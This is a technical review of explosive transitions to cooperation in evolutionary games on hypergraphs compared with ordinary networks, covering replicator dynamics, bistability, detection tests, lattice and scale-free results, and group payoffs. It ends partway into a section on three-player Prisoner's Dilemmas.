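# Explosive transitions to cooperation in evolutionary games on higher-order networks, compared with ordinary networks

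## Games, groups and sudden transitions: the background

An explosive transition to cooperation is a sudden change in the long-run behaviour of a model population. On one side of a threshold, every player ends up defecting. Just past it, there is a second stable outcome in which a large share of the players cooperate, but the population reaches it only if enough players cooperate at the start. In *Explosive Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Higher-Order Networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2024) found such a transition in a population whose members play some games in pairs and some in groups of three, and they attributed it to the groups. In *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, Villegas and Meloni (2026) reproduced the sudden transition in a model where no event involves more than two entities, which raises the question of what the groups contribute.

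The models come from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced into biology in the 1970s. Players keep to a strategy, earn a payoff from it, and occasionally copy someone who earns more, rather than working out their best move.

### Four games for two players

In the simplest games, two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When the choices differ, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The signs of T − 1 and S determine the type of game. Defecting earns more than cooperating against a cooperator if T is above 1, and against a defector if S is below 0.

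In the Prisoner's Dilemma (T above 1, S below 0), defecting is better whatever the other player does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. The survey *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) gives the traditional stories behind the names. The prisoners are two arrested gang members who are held apart. In the Stag Hunt (T below 1, S below 0), two hunters can kill a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry. In the Snowdrift game, also known as Chicken (T above 1, S above 0), snow blocks a road, and each driver would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. The Harmony game (T below 1, S above 0) has no dilemma, since cooperating is always better.

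### From a game to a population

To turn a game into a population process, a modeller places players on a network and lets each one play with all its neighbours. A simulation then picks a player at random, picks one of that player's neighbours, and compares their total payoffs. Under the Fermi imitation rule the player copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−w(π_neighbour − π_player)]),

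where π stands for payoff and w for the strength of selection. With equal payoffs the player copies half the time. If w times the payoff difference is 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is −1, the chance is 27%, so players sometimes copy a neighbour who does worse. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used this rule because one number, w, spans the whole range from random drift to strict imitation of the more successful.

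Now suppose that the population is very large and well mixed, meaning that anyone can meet anyone. Then only the cooperation level ρ matters, the fraction of players who cooperate. A defector meets a cooperator, or a cooperator a defector, at the same rate, ρ(1 − ρ). The net flow towards cooperation is this rate times the difference between the two copying probabilities, which Villegas and Meloni write as ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[w(π_C − π_D)/2], with π_C and π_D the expected payoffs of a cooperator and a defector. For small w the hyperbolic tangent is close to its argument. Apart from a constant that only sets the speed, what remains is the replicator equation:

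dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)(π_C − π_D).

For larger w the two equations differ in pace. Their resting points are the same, because tanh has the same sign as its argument.

The factor ρ(1 − ρ) is positive whenever both strategies are present, so cooperation grows when π_C − π_D is positive, shrinks when it is negative, and stays constant when it is zero. A mixed state where the difference is zero is stable if the difference goes from positive to negative as ρ rises, because a small excess of cooperators then earns less than the defectors and shrinks back. If the difference goes from negative to positive, any small deviation grows and the state is unstable. The two ends, ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, are always fixed points, because there is no other strategy left to copy. Full defection is stable if π_C − π_D is negative when cooperators are rare, and full cooperation is stable if it is positive when defectors are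 rare.

For two-player games the difference is

π_C − π_D = ρ(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)S,

a straight line in ρ that starts at S and ends at 1 − T. The four games are the four ways of choosing the signs of its ends.

| Game | Difference at ρ = 0 (S) | Difference at ρ = 1 (1 − T) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | negative | negative | full defection |
| Snowdrift | positive | negative | stable mixture at ρ = S/(S + T − 1) |
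| Stag Hunt | negative | positive | full defection or full cooperation |
| Harmony | positive | positive | full cooperation |

In the Stag Hunt the mixed state S/(S + T − 1) still exists, but it is unstable and divides the two outcomes. With T = 0.8 and S = −0.1 it lies at one third, so a population ends in full cooperation if it starts with more cooperators than that and in full defection if it starts with fewer. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated all four games with everybody connected to everybody and varied the initial share of cooperators. The results depended on that share only in the Stag Hunt. The outcome can therefore depend on the initial share even without group interactions. In a well-mixed population that interacts in pairs, however, this cannot happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defectors earn more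 than cooperators whatever the share of cooperators.

### Hypergraphs and simplicial complexes

An ordinary network connects players in pairs, while a hypergraph has connections, called hyperedges, that can join any number of players. For example, Ada, Ben and Cleo might form a group of three, Cleo and Dan a pair, and Dan and Eva another pair. Each of these three hyperedges is one game. A player's hyperdegree is the number of games they play, so Cleo and Dan have a hyperdegree of two and the others have one. The hyperdegrees add up to seven places in games, three of which are in the three-player game. The fraction of three-player games, written δ, is measured over places rather than games, so here it is 3/7.

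A simplicial complex is a hypergraph in which every smaller group within a connected group is also a connection. Battiston, Bick and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamics on higher-order networks*, call this condition downward closure. To satisfy it, the five players need three more pairs, Ada with Ben, Ada with Cleo and Ben with Cleo. Cleo now has four games, Ada and Ben have three each, Dan still has two and Eva one, while δ has dropped to 3/13. All the new connections went to players who were already in the group. Battiston and colleagues describe the same effect in large systems, where closure adds connections to members who already have many and makes hyperdegrees far more unequal than in a typical hypergraph. Switching between the two representations may therefore change δ, the number of games and how unequally those games are distributed among players.

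Without the group game, the three new pairs would form a triangle in an ordinary network. Is a three-player game anything more than that triangle?

### When a group is more than its pairs

Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, defines a higher-order interaction as a coupling among three or more elements that no sum of pairwise contributions can reproduce. *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* (2016) applies the same test to games, so a true multiplayer game is one whose payoffs cannot be written as a sum of two-player payoffs. For three players, the test is whether certain numbers are evenly spaced.

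Suppose Ada plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1 against each of the other two players in the triangle, Ben and Cleo. If she cooperates, she earns an average of 1 per game when both of them cooperate, −0.1 when neither does, and 0.45 when exactly one does. If she defects, the corresponding payoffs are 1.1, 0 and 0.55. In both cases, her payoff with one cooperator is halfway between her payoffs with none and with two. This holds for any pairwise payoffs, because what she gets from Ben does not depend on what Cleo does.

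A three-player game has no such constraint. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo can move a boulder only if all three push, and each earns 1 if it moves. A player who pushes with zero, one or two helpers then earns 0, 0 or 1, respectively. These payoffs are not evenly spaced, so no table of pairwise payoffs can produce them. Cleo's effort is worth something to Ada only if Ben pushes too. In the models of the later sections, the payoffs that need not follow even spacing are G and W, which a cooperator and a defector respectively earn when one of their two partners cooperates and the other defects.

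In a well-mixed population, a game that this test classes as a true group game can still evolve like a pair game, because only the difference between the two strategies' payoffs matters. For example, if T and S stay at 1.1 and −0.1, and G is 0.6 and W is 0.7, neither G nor W lies halfway, so this is a true group game. Yet a cooperator earns 0.1 less than a defector for any number of cooperating partners, as in the pair game, so both games have the same replicator equation. Including hyperedges in a model, or even payoffs that do not split into pairs, therefore does not guarantee that the population will behave differently.

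If the payoff difference changes by unequal amounts with each additional cooperating partner, its average is no longer a linear function of ρ, the fraction of cooperators. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) works through the algebra. With two partners, the chances of meeting two, one or no cooperators are ρ², 2ρ(1 − ρ) and (1 − ρ)², so the average payoff difference is quadratic in ρ. A quadratic can cross zero twice between ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, whereas a line can cross only once, and in a game of d players the curve can cross up to d − 1 times. The resting points are alternately stable and unstable, so with two crossings, full defection and a mixed state with many cooperators can both be stable. No two-player game allows this in a well-mixed population. Two crossings are not typical of three-player games, however. If all the payoffs are drawn at random from the same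 distribution, the chance of two crossings is 61/450, or about 14%.

### Continuous and explosive transitions

A transition is a qualitative change in the stable states as some parameter varies. In a continuous transition, the stable cooperation level grows from zero without a jump. The two-player game has a continuous transition at S = 0 when T is above 1, on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game. With T = 1.1, the stable level is about 0.01 at S = 0.001, about 0.09 at S = 0.01, and 0.5 at S = 0.1. This rise is steep but continuous, because every small level of cooperation is stable at some value of S.

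An explosive transition is discontinuous: a stable cooperative state appears at a level well above zero. A simple curve of the kind that a three-player game can produce shows how. Let

π_C − π_D = m − (ρ − 0.4)²,

where m is a parameter that favours cooperation. For negative m the whole curve lies below zero and everybody ends up defecting. At m = 0 its top touches zero at ρ = 0.4. For slightly larger m it crosses zero twice. At m = 0.04 the crossings are at 0.2, where the state is unstable, and at 0.6, where it is stable. Full defection is stable as well, since the curve is still negative at ρ = 0.

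The stable and unstable states appear together at m = 0, which is called the saddle-node point or, in physics, a spinodal. A population with two stable outcomes under the same conditions is bistable, and the unstable state between them is its critical mass. At m = 0.04, a population that starts with more than 20% cooperators reaches 60%, while one that starts with fewer falls to zero. The critical mass shrinks as m grows and vanishes at m = 0.16, beyond which a few cooperators are enough for cooperation to spread.

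A step in the cooperation level and a region with two stable states can occur separately, though writers on the subject often treat them as one phenomenon. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a step on its own. In a public goods game, each cooperator pays into a pot, the group's benefit is r times the total paid in, and all ℓ members share it equally, so each unit paid in returns r/ℓ to the person who paid it. Cooperating therefore loses money at every cooperation level when r is below ℓ and gains money at every level when r is above ℓ. The stable cooperation level jumps from 0 to 1 at r = ℓ, the largest possible step, but no value of r gives two stable outcomes, and there is no critical mass. (At exactly r = ℓ, any mixture of strategies stays where it is.) The payoffs also change by the same amount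 with each additional cooperator, so this game can be broken down into games between pairs. A two-player game makes the same jump if T and S vary together so that it passes directly from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony.

In the Stag Hunt, full cooperation and full defection are both stable, and neither state appears or disappears while T and S stay within the game's range. A plot of simulation results can still show a step, but its location depends on the initial fraction of cooperators. With S = −0.1, for example, the critical mass is 0.1/(1.1 − T). If every run starts with half the players cooperating, the outcome flips from full cooperation to full defection as T passes 0.9. If every run starts with a third cooperating, it flips at 0.8.

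The transitions that Civilini and colleagues call explosive have both features: the new state appears at a high level, and two states are stable over a range of parameters. Evidence for one feature does not establish the other, so it is worth checking which of them each model's simulations or equations support. Neither feature alone indicates group interactions, as Pérez-Reche stresses for jumps and bistability in complex systems generally.

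### How to detect a jump

A steep curve in a simulation is weak evidence of a discontinuous transition, because simulations use finite populations, in which every curve is somewhat smooth. *Explosive phenomena in complex networks* (D'Souza, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a continuous transition mistaken for a discontinuous one. In 2009, researchers studied a network that grows link by link under a rule that delays the formation of a large connected cluster. The cluster formed so abruptly that the transition looked discontinuous and became known as "explosive percolation", but it is continuous in the limit of infinite size. The field has developed better tests than the steepness of a curve.

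One of them looks at the distribution of cooperation levels over time. Under imitation, a strategy that has died out cannot come back, so a finite population eventually ends with all players using the same strategy, and its true long-run distribution is uninformative. Researchers instead use the quasistationary distribution, which is the long-run distribution of cooperation levels given that neither strategy has died out. de Oliveira, da Luz and Fiore (2015), in *Generic finite size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions into absorbing states*, explain how to compute it. Whenever a run is about to lose one of the strategies, the program returns it to a configuration saved earlier in the run. The distribution has one peak near a continuous transition and two near a discontinuous one, one for each stable state, with few observations in between. In a population of N players,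 the peak for full defection lies at 1/N rather than zero, because at least one cooperator has to survive.

The second test measures fluctuations in the cooperation level ρ through the susceptibility, which is N times the variance of ρ. If a population spends half its time near zero and half near 0.6, the variance is 0.09 whatever the population size, so the susceptibility is about 90 for 1,000 players and 900 for 10,000. If each player instead cooperated independently with probability 0.6, the variance would shrink as 1/N and the susceptibility would stay at 0.24. A peak that grows in proportion to N therefore points to two coexisting states. Growth alone is weaker evidence, because fluctuations can also grow with size at a continuous transition, only more slowly. de Oliveira and colleagues checked the proportional growth in five lattice models. They also found that the peak's position approaches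 its infinite-size value with an error of order 1/N, so simulations at a few sizes are enough to extrapolate the threshold.

The third test is for hysteresis, which means that the state depends on the direction from which a parameter reached its present value. If the example above starts with very few cooperators and m rises slowly, cooperation stays near zero until m = 0.16 and then jumps to 0.8. If m is then lowered, cooperation falls gradually from 0.8 to 0.4 and collapses only when m drops below 0. Between m = 0 and m = 0.16, the level of cooperation therefore depends on whether m is rising or falling. Rao and Huang (2026), in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games*, ran such scans in steps of 0.02, starting each step from the final configuration of the last. They also compared 500 with 800 players to see whether the gap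 between the upward and downward curves shrank. This is a sensible precaution, since a scan that moves too fast produces a gap of its own.

A hysteresis scan of the Prisoner's Dilemma can fail to show an upward jump to cooperation, because the jump happens only if the parameter eventually makes a rare cooperator earn more than the defectors. Suppose the parameter is δ, the fraction of three-player games, and a lone cooperator earns the same negative payoff S in groups as in pairs. Full defection is then stable at every δ, so a large well-mixed population that has reached it stays there however many group games are added. The scan shows cooperation collapsing as δ falls but not recovering as δ rises, so the hysteresis loop never closes.

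All these tests need results from individual runs, but published figures often show averages. If many runs in the example start with cooperation levels spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, those that start above the critical mass end in the cooperative state, and the rest end in full defection.

| m | Critical mass | Level in the cooperative state | Share of runs that reach it | Average over all runs |
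|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 75% | 0.525 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 |

No run ends between 0 and 0.4. The last column still rises smoothly from zero, as it would in a continuous transition, because it averages over all runs. That average depends on both the share of runs that succeed, which changes gradually, and the level those runs reach.

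Giving every run the same starting level reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because chance still determines the outcome of runs that start close to the critical mass. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, calculated the odds for 50 players in a game with two stable outcomes and an unstable point at 37.5 players. Under weak selection, a strategy's chance of taking over rises almost in proportion to the number of players who start with it. As selection strengthens, the rise becomes a step, from near 0 to near 1, at the unstable point. The step is also sharper in larger populations. Villegas and Meloni found that the range of starting levels with an uncertain outcome narrows as one over the square root of the population size N, so a population a hundred times larger has a range a tenth as wide.

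Plotting the final cooperation level of every run avoids this problem. Rao and Huang did this with 3,000 runs near the transition. In one of their games on a hypergraph, most runs ended near full defection or near full cooperation. When the groups formed a simplicial complex, the averaged curve became much smoother, which on its own would suggest a continuous transition. But the individual runs ended at a wide range of levels, and the upward and downward scans still gave different results.

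## Cooperation on ordinary networks

Every game on an ordinary network has two players, so these networks are the benchmark for judging what larger groups add. In a well-mixed population, a cooperator's average advantage over a defector is ρ(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)S. This is linear in the fraction of cooperators, ρ, so it can cross zero only once, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is always negative.

When S rises above 0, the game becomes a Snowdrift game and the stable level of cooperation grows continuously from zero. Its initial slope is 1/(T − 1), so it rises more steeply the closer the temptation T is to 1. Even when the rise is steep, a population reaches the stable level from any initial mix of cooperators and defectors.

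Many network studies vary the payoffs differently, using the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. If payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, T = 1 + r and S = −r, with r = c/(b − c). The payoff difference is then −r at every cooperation level. As Hauert and Szabó (2005) point out in *Game theory and physics*, a well-mixed population therefore switches from full cooperation to full defection in a single step at r = 0. On the networks they simulated, cooperation instead declined gradually as r increased.

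### Clusters on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May began the study of games on grids in 1992. Szabó and Tőke describe Nowak and May's model in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. Each player plays its neighbours and itself, and receives 1 when both sides cooperate, T when it defects against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. All players then update at the same time, without randomness, by adopting the strategy of whoever has the highest total payoff among their neighbours and themselves. Cooperators can survive because those inside a cluster benefit from each other. For some values of T, they advance along straight borders while defectors gain along ragged ones.

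As T rises in this model, cooperation changes in sharp steps because payoffs depend on how many neighbours cooperate, which is always a whole number. With four neighbours, a cooperator earns m + 1 if m of them cooperate (the extra 1 is from its game with itself), and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nT. Which of them earns more can change only where nT = m + 1, for example at T = 5/4, 4/3 or 3/2, so changing T between such values has no effect. A sudden step on an ordinary network can therefore be an artefact of each player having only a few neighbours.

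In 1998 Szabó and Tőke replaced Nowak and May's rule with the Fermi rule, updated one random player at a time and used lattices of 200 × 200 to 1,000 × 1,000 players. They expressed chance as a noise level K, which is 1/w in the notation used here. At K = 0.1, traces of the steps remained, and cooperators disappeared at T = 1.8472. At K = 0.5, everybody cooperated up to T = 1.2687, and both strategies coexisted from there until cooperators disappeared at T = 1.6644. Both changes were continuous, and the final level of cooperation no longer depended on the starting pattern.

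However, the game with oneself gives cooperators a large advantage. In a well-mixed population with four partners and a self-game, cooperators would earn on average 1 − 4ρ(T − 1) more than defectors, which is positive when cooperators are rare. The game then acts like a Snowdrift game, with a stable cooperator fraction of 1/[4(T − 1)]. At T = 1.8472, where cooperators die out on the lattice with K = 0.1, this fraction is about 30%. The survival of cooperation in this model is therefore poor evidence that lattices help cooperators.

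Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, removed the self-game and set S just below 0. In a well-mixed population, cooperators then die out whenever T exceeds 1, at any noise level K. On square lattices of up to 2,000 × 2,000 players, they survived at T somewhat above 1. The threshold T below which they survived was highest at K of about 0.32 and fell back to 1 as the noise became very small or very large. At a fixed T only slightly above 1, increasing the noise therefore produces two continuous transitions, the first where cooperators begin to survive and the second where they die out again.

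The arrangement of connections also mattered. On the Kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners, each player has four neighbours, as on the square lattice. The threshold there was 3/2 at zero noise and fell as noise increased. A third lattice, built from tightly connected blocks of four players, has more triangles per player than the Kagome lattice but gave nearly the same results as the square lattice, which has none. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation at low noise needs overlapping triangles that form a connected path across the network. Triangles can therefore change the outcome even in games between pairs, which is a reason to control for them when comparing pairs with groups of three.

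Hauert and Szabó's simulations of the donation game show how little a square lattice can help cooperators. With K = 0.1, cooperators died out at r = 0.02112, so they needed a benefit about 48 times the cost to survive. They did better on random regular graphs, where each player also has four neighbours, but drawn from anywhere in the population. This surprised Hauert and Szabó, because compact clusters are harder to form on such graphs.

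Approximate equations would have been misleading here. The pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbouring players have each combination of strategies, put the threshold at r = 0.290, almost fourteen times the simulated value for the square lattice. Szabó and Tőke's approximation based on clusters of five sites predicted a discontinuous extinction of cooperators, while those based on four and six sites predicted a continuous one. Their simulations supported a continuous extinction, so a discontinuous transition in an approximation is weak evidence that the population it describes has one.

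### Directed percolation

The continuous extinctions on these lattices belong to a class called directed percolation. The name comes from a model of liquid seeping through porous rock, in which channels are open or blocked at random and the liquid can only flow down. The liquid soon stops flowing unless enough channels are open, in which case it can continue indefinitely. If depth stands for time, the same model describes an epidemic in which an infected person can infect neighbours or recover, and the disease cannot return once nobody is infected.

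Cooperation spreads in a similar way when it is rare. A defector can become a cooperator only by copying a neighbour who cooperates, and a cooperator becomes a defector by copying one. Near the threshold, Szabó and Tőke saw small colonies of cooperators that drifted, merged, split and sometimes vanished. When almost everybody cooperated, small groups of defectors behaved the same way.

Models in the same universality class can have very different thresholds, but they follow the same law near the threshold. In these games, the cooperation level is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to a power β, which is about 0.58 for directed percolation in two dimensions. Szabó and Tőke measured β near the threshold where cooperators die out and found 0.56 and 0.59 at their two noise levels. Hauert and Szabó measured 0.57 in the donation game. On random regular graphs the decline was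 linear, so β was 1, the value for directed percolation in four or more dimensions.

An exponent below 1 means that cooperation falls very steeply near the threshold. With β = 0.58, moving the parameter a hundred times closer to the threshold reduces cooperation to about a fourteenth of its level, whereas a linear decline would reduce it to a hundredth. Most of the fall therefore happens in a narrow range, and a simulation that tests only widely spaced parameter values can make it look like a jump. A small lattice can also produce a false jump, because chance can eliminate the last cooperators while their usual level is still well above zero. Hauert and Szabó therefore increased the population from 160,000 to a million players as they approached the threshold.

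Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen conjectured that the directed percolation class generally covers continuous transitions in which a single quantity can die out and cannot restart, provided there are no special symmetries. Changing the lattice or the imitation rule should then move the threshold without changing the exponents. Villegas and Meloni found the same class for a two-player game on a triangular lattice, with a threshold at S = 0.0375 instead of 0. Directed percolation also has no critical mass. On the side of the threshold where cooperation can last, even one cooperator has some chance of starting a lasting population on a very large lattice.

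### Networks with hubs

In the networks discussed so far, all players have the same number of neighbours. In scale-free networks, a few hubs have very many connections and the large majority of players have few. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco studied the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game on such networks in 2005. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reports that they found cooperation became dominant in both games throughout the range of payoffs they considered.

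Players in these models usually add up their payoffs, which gives hubs an advantage. For example, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 30 of them cooperators, earns 30 − 2 = 28. If a defector with only two neighbours, both cooperators, compares its payoff of 2.2 with the hub's, it is very likely to copy the hub. Each neighbour that switches to cooperation raises the hub's payoff. A defecting hub in the same position would earn 33, but its payoff would fall as neighbours copied it and stopped cooperating. *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* credits Santos and Pacheco with identifying the importance of hubs in maintaining cooperation.

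If players instead compared their average payoffs per game, the hub would have 0.56 and the small player 1.1, so the small player would usually keep defecting. How players count payoffs therefore matters as much as the shape of the network. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* likewise found that results on these networks depend strongly on the rules of the dynamics, so the scale-free structure itself is a less general explanation for cooperation.

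### Lattices can reduce cooperation

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in 2004 that spatial structure often hurts cooperators in the Snowdrift game. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) summarises the result. When the costs and benefits of shovelling are scaled so that T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, the stable fraction of cooperators in a well-mixed population is 1 − r. On a lattice, the fraction was higher than this only when r was very small. It was lower at moderate r, and at high r cooperators died out, although some would have survived in a well-mixed population.

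This happens because each player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours. With r = 0.5, a lone cooperator on a square lattice earns 0.5 from each of its four defecting neighbours, or 2 in total. Each of those defectors earns only 1.5, so cooperation can spread. But a defector that touches two cooperators earns 3, while a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 2.5. Cooperators therefore spread outwards more easily than they fill the corners between them. They form thin branches rather than compact blocks, and defectors can exploit them along the branches' long borders.

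On EvoLudo, his online collection of simulations, Hauert describes the result as robust on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, whether players update together or one at a time. The update rule there differs from the Fermi rule in that a player never adopts the strategy of a neighbour who earns less. Hauert was a little more cautious in a later paper, *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (2006), which found that the size of spatial effects depended considerably on the update rule, and that space could help cooperation in Snowdrift-like games but often harmed it.

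### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed a simple rule for regular graphs, where each player has the same number of neighbours, k. In the donation game, natural selection favours cooperation if b/c > k. Fewer neighbours make cooperation easier because a larger share of a cooperator's neighbours then also cooperate.

The rule follows from a more general condition in Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*. Suppose that players occasionally change strategy at random, so that neither strategy disappears for good. Under weak selection, cooperators are then the majority in the long run if

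σ + S > T,

where σ describes the effect of the population's structure. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and on a large regular graph it is (k + 1)/(k − 1). For the donation game this becomes σ − r > 1 + r, or r < 1/(k − 1). Since b/c = 1 + 1/r, that is the same as b/c > k. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, r is 0.1 and b/c is 11, so cooperation is favoured if players have ten neighbours or fewer.

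This result holds for death-birth updating. In each step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with better odds for those who earn more. (In social terms, a random player gives up its strategy and adopts one from its neighbours.) *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives results for other rules. Under imitation updating, the player also counts its own strategy among the candidates, and the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. Under birth-death updating, a successful player reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, and cooperation is never favoured, however large the benefit.

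The order of birth and death matters because it determines who competes with whom. Hauert explains that under birth-death updating, a cooperator competes with its direct neighbours, whom it has just helped. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the empty place and usually not of each other. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, confirmed that under weak selection, no starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors favours cooperation under birth-death updating. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find the effect of update order troubling because real populations do not alternate strictly between one birth and one death.

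*The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of cooperation in cancer, points out that the rule also assumes weak selection and relies on the pair approximation. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations on a square lattice, where k = 4, cooperators needed a b/c of about 48 to survive, rather than 4 or 6. The simulations used the Fermi rule with low noise, where a player compares itself with a neighbour it has just played. So b/c > k is not a general threshold for cooperators to survive on networks.

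### A bistable Prisoner's Dilemma without groups

The same theory produces an exception to the benchmark. Nowak and colleagues present a replicator equation for regular graphs with death-birth updating and weak selection. It has the usual form, but the graph alters the payoffs. With two strategies and more than two neighbours per player, the effect is to add a constant to the payoff difference:

ρ(1 − T) + (1 − ρ)S + m, with m = (k + 1 + S − T)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

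The line moves up by m without changing slope. It still crosses zero at most once, but a line that was entirely negative may now be positive at one end. In the donation game the line is flat, so it changes sign everywhere at once when b/c = k, and the population steps from full defection to full cooperation without bistability.

In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the payoff difference varies with the fraction of cooperators. When T = 1.1 and S = −0.5, for example, cooperators do particularly badly against defectors. In a well-mixed population, the payoff difference rises from −0.5 to −0.1 as that fraction goes from 0 to 1, and cooperators always die out. With four neighbours, m is 0.34, so the difference rises from −0.16 to 0.24. Full defection and full cooperation are then both stable, and the critical mass of cooperators is 0.16/0.40, or 40%.

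In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a network can remove the critical mass. At T = 0.9 and S = −0.1, the critical mass in a well-mixed population is 50%. If each player has few enough neighbours, the upward shift makes the whole line positive, so cooperation grows from any starting fraction of cooperators.

| Game | Well mixed | 20 neighbours | 4 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | full defection | full defection | full cooperation |
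| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 1.1, S = −0.5 | full defection | full defection | bistable, critical mass 40% |
| Stag Hunt, T = 0.9, S = −0.1 | bistable, critical mass 50% | bistable, critical mass 24% | full cooperation |

The second game even has a discontinuous transition. As T falls with S fixed at −0.5 and k at 4, full cooperation becomes stable at T of about 1.32. The critical mass is 100% at that point and shrinks to 40% by T = 1.1. Full defection remains stable throughout. The game therefore has both features of an explosive transition, although it is a Prisoner's Dilemma for every pair of players. However, the new stable state is full cooperation rather than a mixture.

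This prediction comes from an approximate equation, and strong selection may change it. For the donation game with four neighbours, the equation predicts a step at r = 1/3. Hauert and Szabó's simulations on random regular graphs, which used a different update rule and much stronger selection, showed a range of coexistence and a linear decline. Still, the general claim that only group games can make a Prisoner's Dilemma bistable is too strong, even when limited to two strategies and no memory.

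### Other abrupt changes in games between pairs

Szabó and colleagues found a sharp switch in simulations of an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Their players stood in a line and each played the two nearest players on either side. As T rose at a fixed noise level, the population changed from full cooperation to full defection, with no coexistence in between. On a simpler line, where players interact only with the person on either side, cooperators always die out. At a border between the two strategies there, the cooperator earns at most 1 + S and the defector at least T. With two neighbours on each side, borders may move towards the defectors at low T and towards the cooperators at high T, so that one strategy takes over the whole line. This would explain the switch without a critical mass.

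Adding a third strategy can also produce discontinuous transitions. In *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) studied two-player games among cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players, who cooperate at first and then repeat their partner's last move. Tit-for-tat players paid a cost for watching their partners. The networks were square lattices and random regular graphs with four neighbours per player. Depending on T and the cost, they found both continuous and discontinuous transitions, as well as oscillations. With three strategies, ρ alone no longer describes the state of even a well-mixed population, so the argument about one crossing does not apply.

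A third strategy does not by itself cause a jump. The earlier paper *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints* (Szabó, Antal and colleagues) studied the same three strategies on lattices, with an external constraint that made players cooperate with a certain probability. In one, two and three dimensions, the strategies died out through continuous transitions, again in the directed percolation class.

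Punishment is a simpler way to produce bistability. Suppose that cooperators in the game with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1 punish every defector they meet, which lowers the defector's payoff by 0.5 and their own by 0.1. A defector then earns 0.6 from a cooperator, and the cooperator gets −0.2. If punishing cooperators and defectors are the only two types of player, the game becomes a Stag Hunt with a critical mass of one third cooperators.

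However, some players may cooperate without punishing anyone. Doebeli and Hauert describe a two-player model with all four combinations of cooperating or defecting and punishing or not. Without further information, cooperators who do not punish can become more common by chance, because nothing distinguishes them from punishers while everyone cooperates. Defectors can then invade, and they eventually take over. If players can learn whether a partner punishes, and adjust their behaviour accordingly, the population becomes bistable and ends up with either cooperators who punish or defectors who do not, depending on the initial mix.

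Some models on ordinary lattices are harder to classify, because the players are connected in pairs but play games in groups. In Hauert's 2006 model, a cooperator's contribution benefits everyone in a group of N players, and each further contribution is worth w times the one before. If N is 5, w is 1.5, and the first contribution returns half its cost to the contributor, a well-mixed population is bistable, with a critical mass of about 38% cooperators. Hauert also placed this game on a square lattice, where each player had eight neighbours and formed groups with a random selection of them. Each payoff depends on what all the group's members do, so any jump in cooperation in such a model counts as a result about groups.

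## Two- and three-player Prisoner's Dilemmas on random hypergraphs

Civilini and colleagues modelled players who take part in both two-player and three-player games, and varied δ, the fraction of three-player games. When δ is 0, the model is a Prisoner's Dilemma on an ordinary random network, and cooperators die out. When δ is 1, every game has three players. The average number of games per player stays the same as δ changes, so three-player games replace two-player games rather than adding to them.

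### Six payoffs

A three-player game has six payoffs, because a player can cooperate or defect while zero, one or two partners cooperate. Four payoffs carry over from the two-player game. Three cooperators earn 1 each, three defectors earn 0 each, a lone defector earns T, and a lone cooperator earns S. The other two, G and W, apply when one partner cooperates and the other defects. The last column below uses the simulations' main payoffs, T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, with G − W = 0.5.

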